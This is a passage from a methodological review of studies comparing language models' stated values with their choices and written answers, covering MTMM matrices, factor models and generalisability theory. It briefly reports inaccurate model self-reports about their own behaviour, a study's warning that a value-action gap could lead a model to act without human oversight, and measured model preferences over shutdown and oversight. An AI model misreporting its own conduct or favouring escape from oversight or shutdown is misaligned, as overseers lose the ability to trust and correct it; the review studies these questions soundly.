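Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared models with one another, which few studies have done. They had built their dilemmas from statements such as advice to consider the other person's point of view. They asked 25 models to rate these statements, then compared the ratings with the models' recommendations in the dilemmas, using only dilemmas where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. The models' ranking by self-rating often differed from their ranking by recommendation.

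Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This result is more striking than the mismatch in order, but it is weaker evidence because the midpoint of a rating scale has no natural equivalent in a set of dilemmas. Whoever writes the dilemmas can raise or lower every model's score by making the impulsive action more or less tempting.

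### Studies that count mismatches

Two other studies compare each choice with the corresponding stated preference, without correlating whole profiles. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 of Schwartz's more specific values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 combinations of country and topic. A model first rated how much it agreed with a value in a context such as health in Nigeria, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it.

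Shen and colleagues report alignment rates of only .564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and .179 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These are F1 scores, which they calculated by treating disagreement with a value as the outcome to detect:

F1 = 2n_DD / (2n_DD + n_AD + n_DA).

Here n_DD is the number of pairs in which the model rejected the value both times, and the other two terms count the mismatches. The formula leaves out the large majority of pairs, in which the model accepted the value both times.

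| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the value, chose the action for it | 729 | 1,385 |
| Accepted the value, chose the action against it | 415 | 36 |
| Matching pairs, out of 7,392 | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| F1 score | .564 | .179 |
| Kappa, reconstructed from the other rows | about .47 | about .14 |

The share of matches overstates agreement, because two methods that both accept most values will often match by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It shows moderate agreement for GPT-4o-mini and very little for GPT-3.5-turbo, but these kappa values are rough because they are reconstructed from F1 scores averaged over contexts.

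In almost all of GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value but chose the action that expressed it. On these figures it chose the action that expressed the value about 97 per cent of the time, so its choices could hardly reflect differences between values. Claude Sonnet 4 more often did the opposite, accepting a value but choosing the action against it in 903 cases and rejecting a value but choosing the action that expressed it in 203.

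Some mismatches may arise because an action doesn't clearly represent the value it is meant to test. In one example about work in India, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as an endorsement of social power, and they warn that such a gap could lead a model to act without human oversight. But the action also describes ordinary management, so a model could choose it and still consistently reject dominance.

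The pairs of actions also differ from dilemmas because each pair concerns only one value, so a model can choose in favour of all 56 values without giving anything up. The task is closer to a yes-or-no survey about behaviour than to a test of priorities.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, studied principles, such as accepting one death to save five people. They put 23 general questions to the models in ten paraphrases each, then presented several concrete cases for every question. Their main measure is the absolute change in how often a model follows a principle,

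D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|.

The average deviation was .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a deviation of .371 might endorse a principle in 90 per cent of the paraphrases but follow it in about 53 per cent of the cases. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84 per cent of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the questions asked for one of two answers.

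Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It averaged .697 for GPT-4.1 and .424 for Gemini. They interpret this difference as a sign that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply, but they calculated both measures from the same visible answers, so neither can show what happens inside a model. The divergence is also very sensitive to probabilities near zero. For one question about risk, GPT's deviation was 1.0, meaning its preference reversed completely. The divergence is then infinite, so the reported value of 2.514 must depend on how the researchers adjusted the zeros.

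A model's dilemma choice can deviate from its survey answer without contradicting it. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it accordingly had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would kill two people, it kept the car on course. The researchers counted this as a deviation, although the general question did not cover sacrificing two people.

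In another example that is harder to excuse, GPT chose an attractive partner over a slightly richer one when playing a man named Peter, but did the opposite when playing a woman named Kate, with income and looks unchanged. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender. The reversal shows a sensitivity to gender that the general question misses, but it does not show which answer, if either, reflects a lasting priority.

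### What forcing a choice contributes

Most of these studies require the model to take a side in at least one task:

| Study | Models compared | Content | Abstract task | Situations | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiu and colleagues | 2 | 16 values for AI | Choice of two names | Choice of two actions | Profile |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 24 | The same 16 values | Two names, with or without neutral answers | Two actions, with or without neutral answers | Profile |
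| Huang and colleagues | 10 | Schwartz's ten values | Ratings | Choice of four actions | Profile |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | 10 | Schwartz's ten values | Ratings | Free text | Shift in each value |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 | Four personality traits | Ratings | Free text that must recommend one action | Across models |
| Shen and colleagues | 7 | 56 specific values | Ratings | Actions for or against one value | Matches |
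| Gu and colleagues | 2 | 23 principles | Choice of two answers | Choice of two answers | Shift in each principle |

None of the comparisons described here includes Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity. Passing it would require that, across models, survey scores for benevolence predict benevolent choices better than survey scores for universalism do.

A forced choice has an advantage over a rating, because a model can rate ten values highly but cannot choose two conflicting actions. It can also reduce bias towards socially desirable answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compared the two formats for personality traits in nine models. Ratings were strongly biased towards socially desirable answers, but the bias was much smaller when the models had to compare statements matched for desirability.

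The two actions in a dilemma must be matched, because if one sounds kinder or more competent than the other, a forced choice may measure that difference instead of the value behind the choice. Chiu and colleagues asked Claude to write dilemmas with no definite answer, but people checked only whether the listed values supported the actions. One practical way to match the actions is to choose dilemmas on which people split evenly, as Taubenfeld and colleagues could.

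Forcing a choice also makes a model answer where it would otherwise hedge. Taubenfeld and colleagues let the models write freely but told them to commit to one action, because models tend to give neutral advice in dilemmas. The resulting scores describe what a model recommends when a user insists on a clear answer. They may poorly predict the more cautious advice it gives when nobody insists, and a survey that disagrees with the scores could still agree with that advice.

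Forced options cannot account for all of the disagreement, since the models tested by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues wrote freely and their priorities still shifted. In the comparison of 16 values, forcing a choice seems to have lowered agreement mainly through the abstract questions. Agreement for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about .2 to .7 when those questions no longer forced a choice, even though the dilemmas still did. Unless the new wording produced most of that rise, many of the model's original stated preferences came from comparisons where it would have declined to choose.

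## Do surveys and choices agree with what models write?

Questionnaires predict a model's written answers poorly, and its choices seem to predict them only somewhat better. The exact figures are uncertain because researchers have to score the text for values, and different scorers often disagree about the same text.

### Questionnaires and probable answers

For eight open models, Song and colleagues compared questionnaire profiles with the probability that each model would write certain prewritten answers. The value labels for these answers came from human data, so the researchers did not need a scorer. They also compared the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ. The figures below are rank correlations across Schwartz's ten values.

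| Model | Two versions of the PVQ | 40-item PVQ and answer probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .81 | .27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .42 | .26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .46 | .45 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .67 | .52 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .85 | −.08 |
| **Mean** | **.74** | **.31** |

The 21-item version agreed with the probabilities about as weakly, averaging .28. Both versions of the PVQ use portraits and the same six labels, so the .74 agreement between them is closer to a measure of reliability than of convergent validity. It is still a useful comparison for the other column. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probabilities agreed with the longer questionnaire almost as well as the shorter questionnaire did.

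The average correlation of .31 is weak evidence that a questionnaire captures anything specific to a model. Song and colleagues publish each model's scores, so one model's questionnaire can be paired with another model's probabilities. These mismatched pairs still have an average correlation of about .23, which means most of the agreement comes from a profile that the models share. Seven of the eight models gave answers labelled benevolence the highest score, and hedonism was among the lowest three values for all eight.

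Part of that shared profile may come from the length of the answers, because summing log-probabilities penalises long ones. If the benevolence answers were shorter than the hedonism answers, benevolence would score higher in every model. When Song and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens instead, the correlations with the two questionnaires fell from .31 and .28 to −.04 and −.16. The questionnaires agree with each other far better than with the probabilities under either scoring rule, and the probabilities agree with them at all only when summed.

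The probability scores may also be too noisy to agree with any other measure. If a value influences a model's answers, items with the same value label should get similar scores. In the 40-item PVQ, the labels explained 53 per cent of the variation in item scores, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. They explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the probability scores, the level expected by chance. When people rated how similar the same answers were to their own thoughts, the labels explained 8 per cent of the variation, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, so the labels carry some information about people.

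Song and colleagues take the missing pattern as a sign that models answer questionnaires consistently largely because they recognise what the items measure. But an average over items with so little in common is also likely to be unreliable, so a different set of benevolence answers might give a quite different benevolence score. The weak correlation with the questionnaires could therefore come from a poor measure of what models write, and need not mean that their writing conflicts with the values they report.

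### The human comparison

If a questionnaire does not predict people's answers, we cannot expect it to predict a model's. Song and colleagues found that people identify more with answers whose labels match their own questionnaire profiles, but the link is tiny. Across 24,320 ratings from 559 participants, the partial correlation was .06. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the match explained less than half a per cent of the remaining variation in the ratings.

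People's profiles might still agree at least as well as the models' do, because a single rating is much noisier than a profile averaged over many answers. Most participants rated answers to only eight queries, too few to give each person a profile. People also rated answers they were shown, whereas the models' scores came from the probability of writing those answers. The check therefore shows that some agreement is reasonable to expect, but it gives no human figure to compare with .31.

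Personas offer another test, because they should produce larger differences than those between models. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to play people of a certain gender, age, political orientation or level of education. They then used cosine similarity to compare the changes in each value profile with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of differences point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

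| Persona | 40-item PVQ | Answer probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .05 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .65 |
| Right-wing | .70 | −.69 |
| Male | .68 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .62 |
| Below university education | .53 | −.40 |
| University education | .10 | .35 |
| **Mean** | **.60** | **−.03** |

The personas changed the answer probabilities, but on average not in the direction of the human differences. This may be because the answers were fixed text written by GPT-4o, and a model playing someone over 80 would probably use other words. The persona would then make GPT-4o's answers less probable whatever values they express, and would reduce the probability of long answers the most. The result is strong evidence that the two measures respond differently to a persona, but weaker evidence that the model would write out of character in its own words.

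Training models to follow instructions also affected the two measures differently. When four models were compared before and after this training, questionnaire scores for prosocial characteristics rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding probability scores rose in seven and fell in five.

### Self-reports and rated behaviour

Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with text the models wrote. He studied behavioural tendencies, such as how cautious or wordy a model is, rather than values, so his results don't belong in a matrix of values. But he correlated scores across models, which few studies of values have done, and he had people rate the text.

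The models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language", on a five-point scale, 30 times each. The ratings formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers). The models described themselves very consistently, with scores from the first 15 runs correlating at least .965 with scores from the last 15.

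Each model then answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 texts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these texts for all five tendencies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the texts except those by models from its own company.

| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
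| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| **Mean** | **.09** | **.13** | **.51** | |

The last column matters because the highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, the self-reports have a reliability of about .98, so the highest expected correlation is √(.98 × .62), or .78, far above the observed −.14. People saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' self-reports did not reflect them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

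People and judges largely agreed about which models showed more of a tendency, so too little variation between models cannot explain the average of .09. Their agreement of .51 may be somewhat inflated, since Contreras chose the 300 texts to cover the full range of the judges' scores. A bigger limitation is that only four prompts were aimed at each tendency, and a different four might have brought out differences that better match the self-reports.

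Verbosity is a partial exception. The highest correlation to expect is only about .56, and the observed correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of that. But with 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the number of words, though it correlated .35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help. If the exception is real, the self-reports may reflect a habit of adding extras more than the length of the answers.

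Self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with language model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, even though people and the judges agreed quite well with each other. A researcher who used only the language model judges would have concluded that the self-reports are reasonably valid, the opposite of what they would conclude from people's ratings.

The models' self-reports also disagreed with their choices. Contreras wrote 60 short scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour, in which a model picked the response it would be most likely to give. Across models, scores from the scenarios and from the statements correlated −.07 on average. Agreement is therefore weak even between ratings and choices on a questionnaire, not only between a questionnaire and what a model writes freely. Low reliability could explain some of this, because there were only five scenarios for each kind of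 behaviour.

### The same situations by three methods

For values themselves, STONIC comes closest to a crossed design. Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations from four existing collections:

| Collection | Situations | Prewritten responses to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Portrait (queries and personal conflicts) | 104 | 5 |
| AIRiskDilemmas (decisions by AI systems) | 3,000 | 2 |
| DailyDilemmas (everyday life) | 1,360 | 2 |
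| MoralChoice (short moral scenarios) | 680 | 2 |

The panel had 35 configurations, each a model version with fixed settings. Twenty were chat or instruction-following models and 15 were base models. For every situation, each configuration rated the prewritten responses separately, chose between them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. ValueLlama then scored the values expressed in the prewritten responses and in the configurations' own answers. The design measures ten values by three methods, using the same situations for each method.

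The three methods can produce three different answers to the same problem. In one situation about divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won every comparison. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan for regaining control.

Chetvergov and colleagues report how well the profiles agree within each configuration:

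| Methods | Configurations | Median profile correlation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings and choices | 17 | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | .50 | .13 to .70 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | .43 | −.48 to .66 |
| 40-item PVQ and free answers | 14 | .04 | −.18 to .46 |

The ratings in the first three rows are for responses to the same situations the models wrote about, whereas the PVQ questionnaire describes people unrelated to those situations. The difference between .43 and .04 suggests that using the same situations improves agreement, but the two rows also differ in what the model rates.

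The high figure for ratings and choices is weaker evidence about values than it seems. Three of the four collections have only two responses per situation. Suppose ValueLlama describes those responses by the value profiles a and b. If the model rates the first response higher, its rating profile for that situation is a positive multiple of a − b. Its choice profile is a − b if it chooses the first response and b − a if it chooses the second, so the rating and choice profiles point in exactly the same direction or in opposite directions, whatever a and b are. A model that chose the responses it rated highly would therefore get similar profiles from both methods even if the value labels were meaningless.

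Comparing ratings directly with choices avoids the labels. Of the 35 configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers for an estimate, and in every collection all 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher. Ten also met the requirements for coverage, statistical significance and consistency that Chetvergov and colleagues had fixed in advance. A typical configuration among the ten chose the higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The 18 configurations without an estimate lacked usable data, mostly because they were base models that did not keep to the answer format, so the figure of ten out of 35 understates how well ratings predict choices in models that can do the task.

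Free answers are harder to connect with the other methods. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the profile of each free answer with the model's ratings for the same situation and for a random situation from the same collection. Matching the situation raised cosine similarity by a median of only .07, compared with about .67 for ratings and choices, although the second figure has the advantage just described. The correlations of .43 and .50 must therefore come mainly from overall tendencies, such as favouring benevolence in general. Those tendencies may be common to most models, as they were in the probability data, but the study does not include mismatched pairs of models to test this.

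### Choosing one's own answer

Chetvergov and colleagues also found a much closer link between writing and choosing. They asked each model to choose between its own free answer and a prewritten response, again in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prewritten response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median score of .79. A model would score .79 if, for example, it chose its own answer in 85 per cent of comparisons, chose the prewritten one in 6 per cent, and switched in the other 9 per cent.

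This shows that the models consistently choose their own answers, but their values may not be the reason. A model may favor its own writing style, and its answer can address the situation in more detail than a short prewritten action. Having each model choose between its own answer and another model's answer of similar length would help separate these explanations.

The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. The share of choices that went to the first option ranged from 39 to 66 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. For many models the bias was only a few percentage points, which is enough to be statistically significant with thousands of comparisons. But in a study that used a single order, a bias of 16 points could easily decide which of two closely matched values is chosen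 more often.

### Why STONIC does not claim a shared profile

Chetvergov and colleagues had decided not to claim that two methods show the same value profile unless a configuration had usable value scores for at least 80 per cent of the situations in each collection. They counted a free answer as missing if ValueLlama detected no value in it. This happened with 46.9 per cent of the free answers, so no configuration met the rule.

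The study therefore leaves the question of a shared profile open. The strict rule is justified because if a scorer detects values only in blunt statements, the profile describes a model's blunt answers and ignores the rest. An answer without a score may still express a value. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers in which ValueLlama found no value and another scorer found a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit statement about values. They chose these answers because the scorers disagreed, so the eight cases do not show how often ValueLlama misses a value.

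Counting missing answers as zeros would have hidden the problem, because a model that mentioned security in ways ValueLlama could not detect would have appeared to give security no weight.

### Five readings of the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues scored the free answers in five ways to see how much the results depend on the scorer. Two start from short statements that a parser extracts, and the other three use the text directly.

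| Scorer | What it reports | Answers with any value | Answers with several values | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parser, then ValueLlama | Support or opposition | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31% |
| Parser, then DeBERTa | Presence | 96.3% | 0.3% | 59% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | Presence | 97.1% | 1.1% | |
| DeBERTa on the whole text | Presence | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82% |
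| FULCRA | Support or opposition | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32% |

Some of the disagreements between scorers are easy to understand. DeBERTa often labelled explicit concern for the environment as universalism, while ValueLlama returned nothing. An answer about breaking the law and fearing arrest could count as conformity when a scorer read the text directly, but as security after the parser had extracted a statement from it. Some disagreement is also justified, for example when an answer mentions power only to reject it.

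The differences do not average out over thousands of answers. When ValueLlama and DeBERTa scored the same extracted statements, their profiles of a model had a median correlation of .39, and they agreed on the top value for 18 per cent of the configurations. ValueLlama ranked universalism second from last, while DeBERTa ranked it among the top three. The correlation between the two scorers on the same statements was thus lower than the correlation between ValueLlama's profiles of choices and free answers, which was .50.

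A single score mixes how often a value comes up with what the model says about it, which is part of the problem. ValueLlama detected universalism in only 4.5 per cent of the free answers, but nearly all of those supported it. It detected self-direction in 28.5 per cent, where opposition was much more common. Self-direction still ranked fifth, while universalism ranked ninth. A value can therefore rank low because few situations involve it, even if the model supports it in all of them.

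Human annotators provide an outside check. Chetvergov and colleagues compared three of the scorers with the majority labels on their 200 annotated answers, using F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Scorer | Answers compared | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FULCRA | 91 | .806 |
| Parser, then DeBERTa | 200 | .629 |
| Parser, then ValueLlama | 200 | .329 |

ValueLlama, which supplied the study's main profiles, agreed least with the annotators. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the annotators labeled whether a value was present, while ValueLlama classifies whether a text supports or opposes it. FULCRA agreed with the annotators most, but it found several values in almost every answer, and its two highest scores were nearly always tied. Its scores can therefore be used to identify the values in a text, but rarely to determine which one ranks highest.

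With each of the five scorers, Chetvergov and colleagues almost always found that a model's free answers were slightly more similar to its ratings and choices for the same situation than to those for a random one. A claim that free answers are weakly linked to ratings and choices therefore depends less on the choice of scorer than a claim about which value a model expresses most.

### Longer answers and harder conflicts

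Even with one scorer, the values a model expresses in writing can depend on how much it writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices in everyday dilemmas with long answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. They tested five small open models, each before and after alignment training. The models had to begin with the arguments for the values they most preferred. GPT-4o labeled each argument with values from a list of 301, and values that first appeared earlier scored higher.

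The long answers correlated only weakly with the short choices, whether they contained 5, 10 or 20 arguments, though alignment training generally improved the match. Answers of different lengths also disagreed with each other, but those with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those with 5.

The scoring method may contribute to the weak correlations. A value that GPT-4o assigns to many arguments has more chances to appear early in an answer, so its score partly reflects how widely it applies. Nair and Wang found that higher-scoring values appeared in more varied arguments, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with a real preference. Random error also matters, particularly for OLMo 7B, whose long answers were inconsistent even when it answered the same dilemmas again at the same length.

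Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared the survey with written answers to value conflicts, without limiting the answers' length. They then gave the same ten models new versions of the conflicts, in which the model had to argue as a person with a stake in one side. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores correlated with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' scores did with each other. Arguing for a value instead of against it changed the value's score by 2.46 points on average, far more than the largest average shift between the survey and the ordinary conflicts (0.99).

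A model that argues a case on request has not necessarily changed its priorities. In a more telling comparison, models made the decision themselves but were told that delay would cause a systemic failure and that they could not compromise. Scores for security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average, while scores for hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. Tradition had gained 0.78 points between the survey and the ordinary conflicts, but it lost 0.54 under pressure. With only the urgent conflicts, the gap between what models report and what they write would have been much smaller for tradition.

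## How much of a score belongs to the method?

When two methods disagree, the correlation between them does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from random error. Researchers can estimate both by dividing the variance of the scores into parts. If several models answer questions about several values by several methods, and answer each question more than once, the scores can vary in eight ways:

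| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Every method puts security above power in all models |
| Method | One method gives higher scores than another for all models and values |
| Value × method | Dilemmas raise security in all models |
| Model | One model scores high on every value by every method |
| Model × value | By every method, one model puts more weight on security than the others do |
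| Model × method | One model rates every value highly in surveys |
| Model × value × method | One model puts more weight on security than the others do, but only in dilemmas |
| Noise | A model changes its answer when asked the same question again |

The first three parts are the same for every model, so they don't affect a correlation across models. Campbell and Fiske's matrix therefore reflects only the other five.

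### From average correlations to shares of variance

Schmitt and Stults's *Methodology Review* describes a simple way to estimate these shares from a matrix, using the same subtraction as the covariance formulas for a crossed design. The average correlation between scores that differ in both trait and method estimates the share due to the respondent's general level. Subtracting it from the average correlation between scores that share only a method estimates the method's share, and subtracting it from the average correlation between scores that share only a trait estimates the trait's share.

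Their example comes from a 1980 study by King and colleagues in which five raters, treated as methods, judged people on four aspects of performance. The average correlation was .29 when both the aspect and the rater differed, .52 when the same rater judged different aspects, and .42 when different raters judged the same aspect. The last column below applies the same calculations to the invented matrix for security, benevolence and universalism.

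| Part | Calculation | Human ratings | Invented matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General level | Average when both differ | 29% | 19.5% |
| Method | Same-method average minus general part | 23% | 19.5% |
| Trait or value | Same-trait average minus general part | 13% | 27.7% |
| Three-way interaction | Average reliability minus the parts above | 35%, including noise | 7.8% |
| Noise | 1 minus average reliability | | 25.4% |

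The raters' overall impressions of people contributed more to these ratings than the specific aspects they were supposed to judge. Researchers can separate the last two parts only if they have repeated measurements or a known reliability, and in most applications they have neither.

This calculation assumes that the parts are unrelated and that every method contributes equally. It also produces a single figure for the whole matrix. In the invented example, 27.7 per cent is an average over security, which the methods measured well, and benevolence, which they did not separate from universalism.

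### Factor models and small panels

Confirmatory factor analysis can estimate the shares for each measure separately. In the general version, every score depends on one value factor and one method factor:

score = λV + γM + error.

If all the variables are standardised and V and M are unrelated, the value accounts for λ² of the variance and the method for γ². With λ = .7 and γ = .5, for example, 49 per cent belongs to the value, 25 per cent to the method and 26 per cent to neither.

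The analysis has to estimate many quantities relative to the data available. Three values and three methods give nine scores, which have 45 variances and covariances. From these, the analysis has to estimate 33 quantities: 18 coefficients (λ and γ), nine error variances and six correlations between factors.

In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey tested the general model on 255 matrices built from surveys of 1,556 American schoolboys and on 180 matrices of simulated data. The model gave a proper solution for only 24 per cent of the real matrices and 22 per cent of the simulated ones. Typical failures are estimates that never converge and impossible results such as a negative variance. For small matrices with small samples, the model failed on all the real data and 90 per cent of the simulated data.

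An alternative model drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of scores from the same method correlate. It gave proper solutions for 99 and 96 per cent of the matrices. But it assumes that the effects of different methods are unrelated, so if surveys and dilemmas shared a bias, the analysis would attribute it to the value. Marsh and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which factor model to use, and that the general model often fails even on data simulated to fit it.

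The usual minimum of 100 respondents comes from simulations of simpler factor models. Panels of language models rarely reach even that number, so they need a method that works with fewer respondents.

### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, uses analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, including the method. Every model must answer every question by every method, ideally several times, but the analysis can be done with a handful of models. Researchers use the estimates to predict how dependable a score would be with more methods or repetitions.

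*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses the same theory to show why a longer test may not help. Messing had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average safety score, while differences between answers within a hazard category accounted for 20.8 per cent. Judging more answers reduces only the parts of the variance that vary from answer to answer, and the part due to the choice of judge shrinks only with more judges. Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and asking everything eight times would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

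Such predictions require deciding what counts as a sample. Messing usually treats judges as deliberately chosen and does not generalise to all possible judges. A researcher who wants to know what a model values, regardless of method, has to treat the methods used as a sample from a larger set that could have been used. This is a strong assumption, because nobody draws methods at random.

### Fifteen outcomes by five methods

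Hung made that assumption in the most complete variance study of model preferences so far. He put his 15 welfare outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and running as several copies at once, to eight models by five methods, five times each:

- forced choices between two outcomes
- predictions of their own forced choices
- a ramp of costs described in numbers
- a ramp of costs described in words
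- exchange rates that they stated directly

Analysis of variance needs a score in every cell, but 158 of the 3,000 cells had none. Hung therefore dropped the three models with gaps (Claude, Llama and Hermes) and analysed the other five. The outcomes take the place of values in his results:

| Part | What it contains | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | The order that all models and methods have in common | .1883 | 17.9% |
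| Method × outcome | Changes in that order that a method produces in all models | .3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | One model's departures from the common order, by every method | .0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × method × outcome | One model's departures by one method only | .1963 | 18.6% |
| Noise | Differences between repetitions | .3279 | 31.1% |

The remaining parts (model, method, and model × method) are zero because Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and method. His main result compares the two parts that distinguish one model's profile from another's:

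.1963 / (.1963 + .0279) = .876.

Of what seems distinctive about a model's preferences, 87.6 per cent changes with the method. The method's share of the whole score is smaller. When the table's entries are added up, 48.3 per cent of the total variance involves the method, 20.6 per cent does not, and 31.1 per cent is noise.

Hung checked whether differences in precision could produce the ratio of .876, since a utility fitted to 30 choices is a finer measure than a switch point on a ramp of five levels. He simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model's answers under all five methods came from a single set of preferences. Even with no method effect, the ratio averaged .278. It stayed below .365 in 95 per cent of the simulations and never exceeded .442, so such differences in precision cannot explain the observed value.

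### How dependable is a profile?

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that should survive a fresh draw of methods and repetitions. With k methods and n repetitions, Hung's formula is

G = s_MO / (s_MO + s_MKO / k + s_E / kn),

where s_MO is the model × outcome variance, s_MKO the three-way variance and s_E the noise. For his full design, this gives

.0279 / (.0279 + .1963/5 + .3279/25) = .348.

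For one method asked once, the coefficient is .0279 / (.0279 + .1963 + .3279), or .051. Hung concludes that a study with a single method reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. But his coefficient covers only the differences between models. A researcher who wants to know how one model orders the outcomes can also count the order that all the models share. Adding the outcome variance to the signal and the method × outcome variance to the error raises the coefficients to .65 for the full design and .21 for one method asked once.

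The same figures predict how well two methods should agree about a single model. If each method asks every question five times, the expected profile correlation is

(.1883 + .0279) / (.1883 + .0279 + .3124 + .1963 + .3279/5) ≈ .27.

For profiles from two different models, the .0279 drops out of the numerator and the expected correlation is about .24. These figures are close to the .31 and .23 found for questionnaires and answer probabilities in Song and colleagues' data. In both cases, most of the limited agreement comes from a profile the models share.

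More repetitions would hardly help:

| Methods | Repetitions | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | .348 |
| 5 | 10 | .378 |
| 10 | 5 | .516 |
| 20 | 5 | .681 |
| 40 | 5 | .810 |

Even with unlimited repetitions, the coefficient for five methods could not exceed .0279 / (.0279 + .1963/5), or about .42. By the formula, a coefficient of .80, a common standard for decisions about an individual case, requires about 38 methods.

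That number is very uncertain. If we treat the models and methods as random samples, a rough 95 per cent interval is about .04 to .58 for the coefficient of .348 and about .73 to .99 for the ratio of .876. The number of methods needed could then be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred. The estimate also assumes that new methods would differ from each other as much as Hung's five did. Improving the methods might reduce the number needed, but adding minor variations of the same method would help little.

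### Agreement within families of methods

Some of Hung's methods agreed almost perfectly. He averaged each method's scores over all eight models and correlated the resulting profiles:

| Methods | Correlation over 15 outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Forced choice and prediction of that choice | .99 |
| Numerical ramp and verbal ramp | .86 |
| Forced choice and numerical ramp | .01 |
| Forced choice and verbal ramp | −.29 |

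The two methods in the first pair are far from independent, so the .99 is closer to a reliability than to a validity. A study that used only this pair could have reported the .99 as excellent convergent validity.

The low correlations are based on only 15 outcomes, so their intervals are wide, from about −.50 to .52 for the numerical ramp and from −.70 to .26 for the verbal one. These intervals rule out strong agreement between forced choices and ramps but not a moderate positive correlation. The correlations compare averages over models, so they reflect the method × outcome part of the variance, whereas the .876 measures how far the differences between models depend on the method.

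The scoring mistake that Hung could not rule out in the verbal ramp might explain the −.29. A complete reversal of the scoring is unlikely, because correcting it would turn the .86 correlation with the numerical ramp into −.86, and the two ramps differ only in how they describe the costs. A mistake affecting only the favourable outcomes remains possible. The main result doesn't depend on this ramp, since dropping any one method leaves the ratio between .813 and .934.

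### Which outcomes survive a change of method

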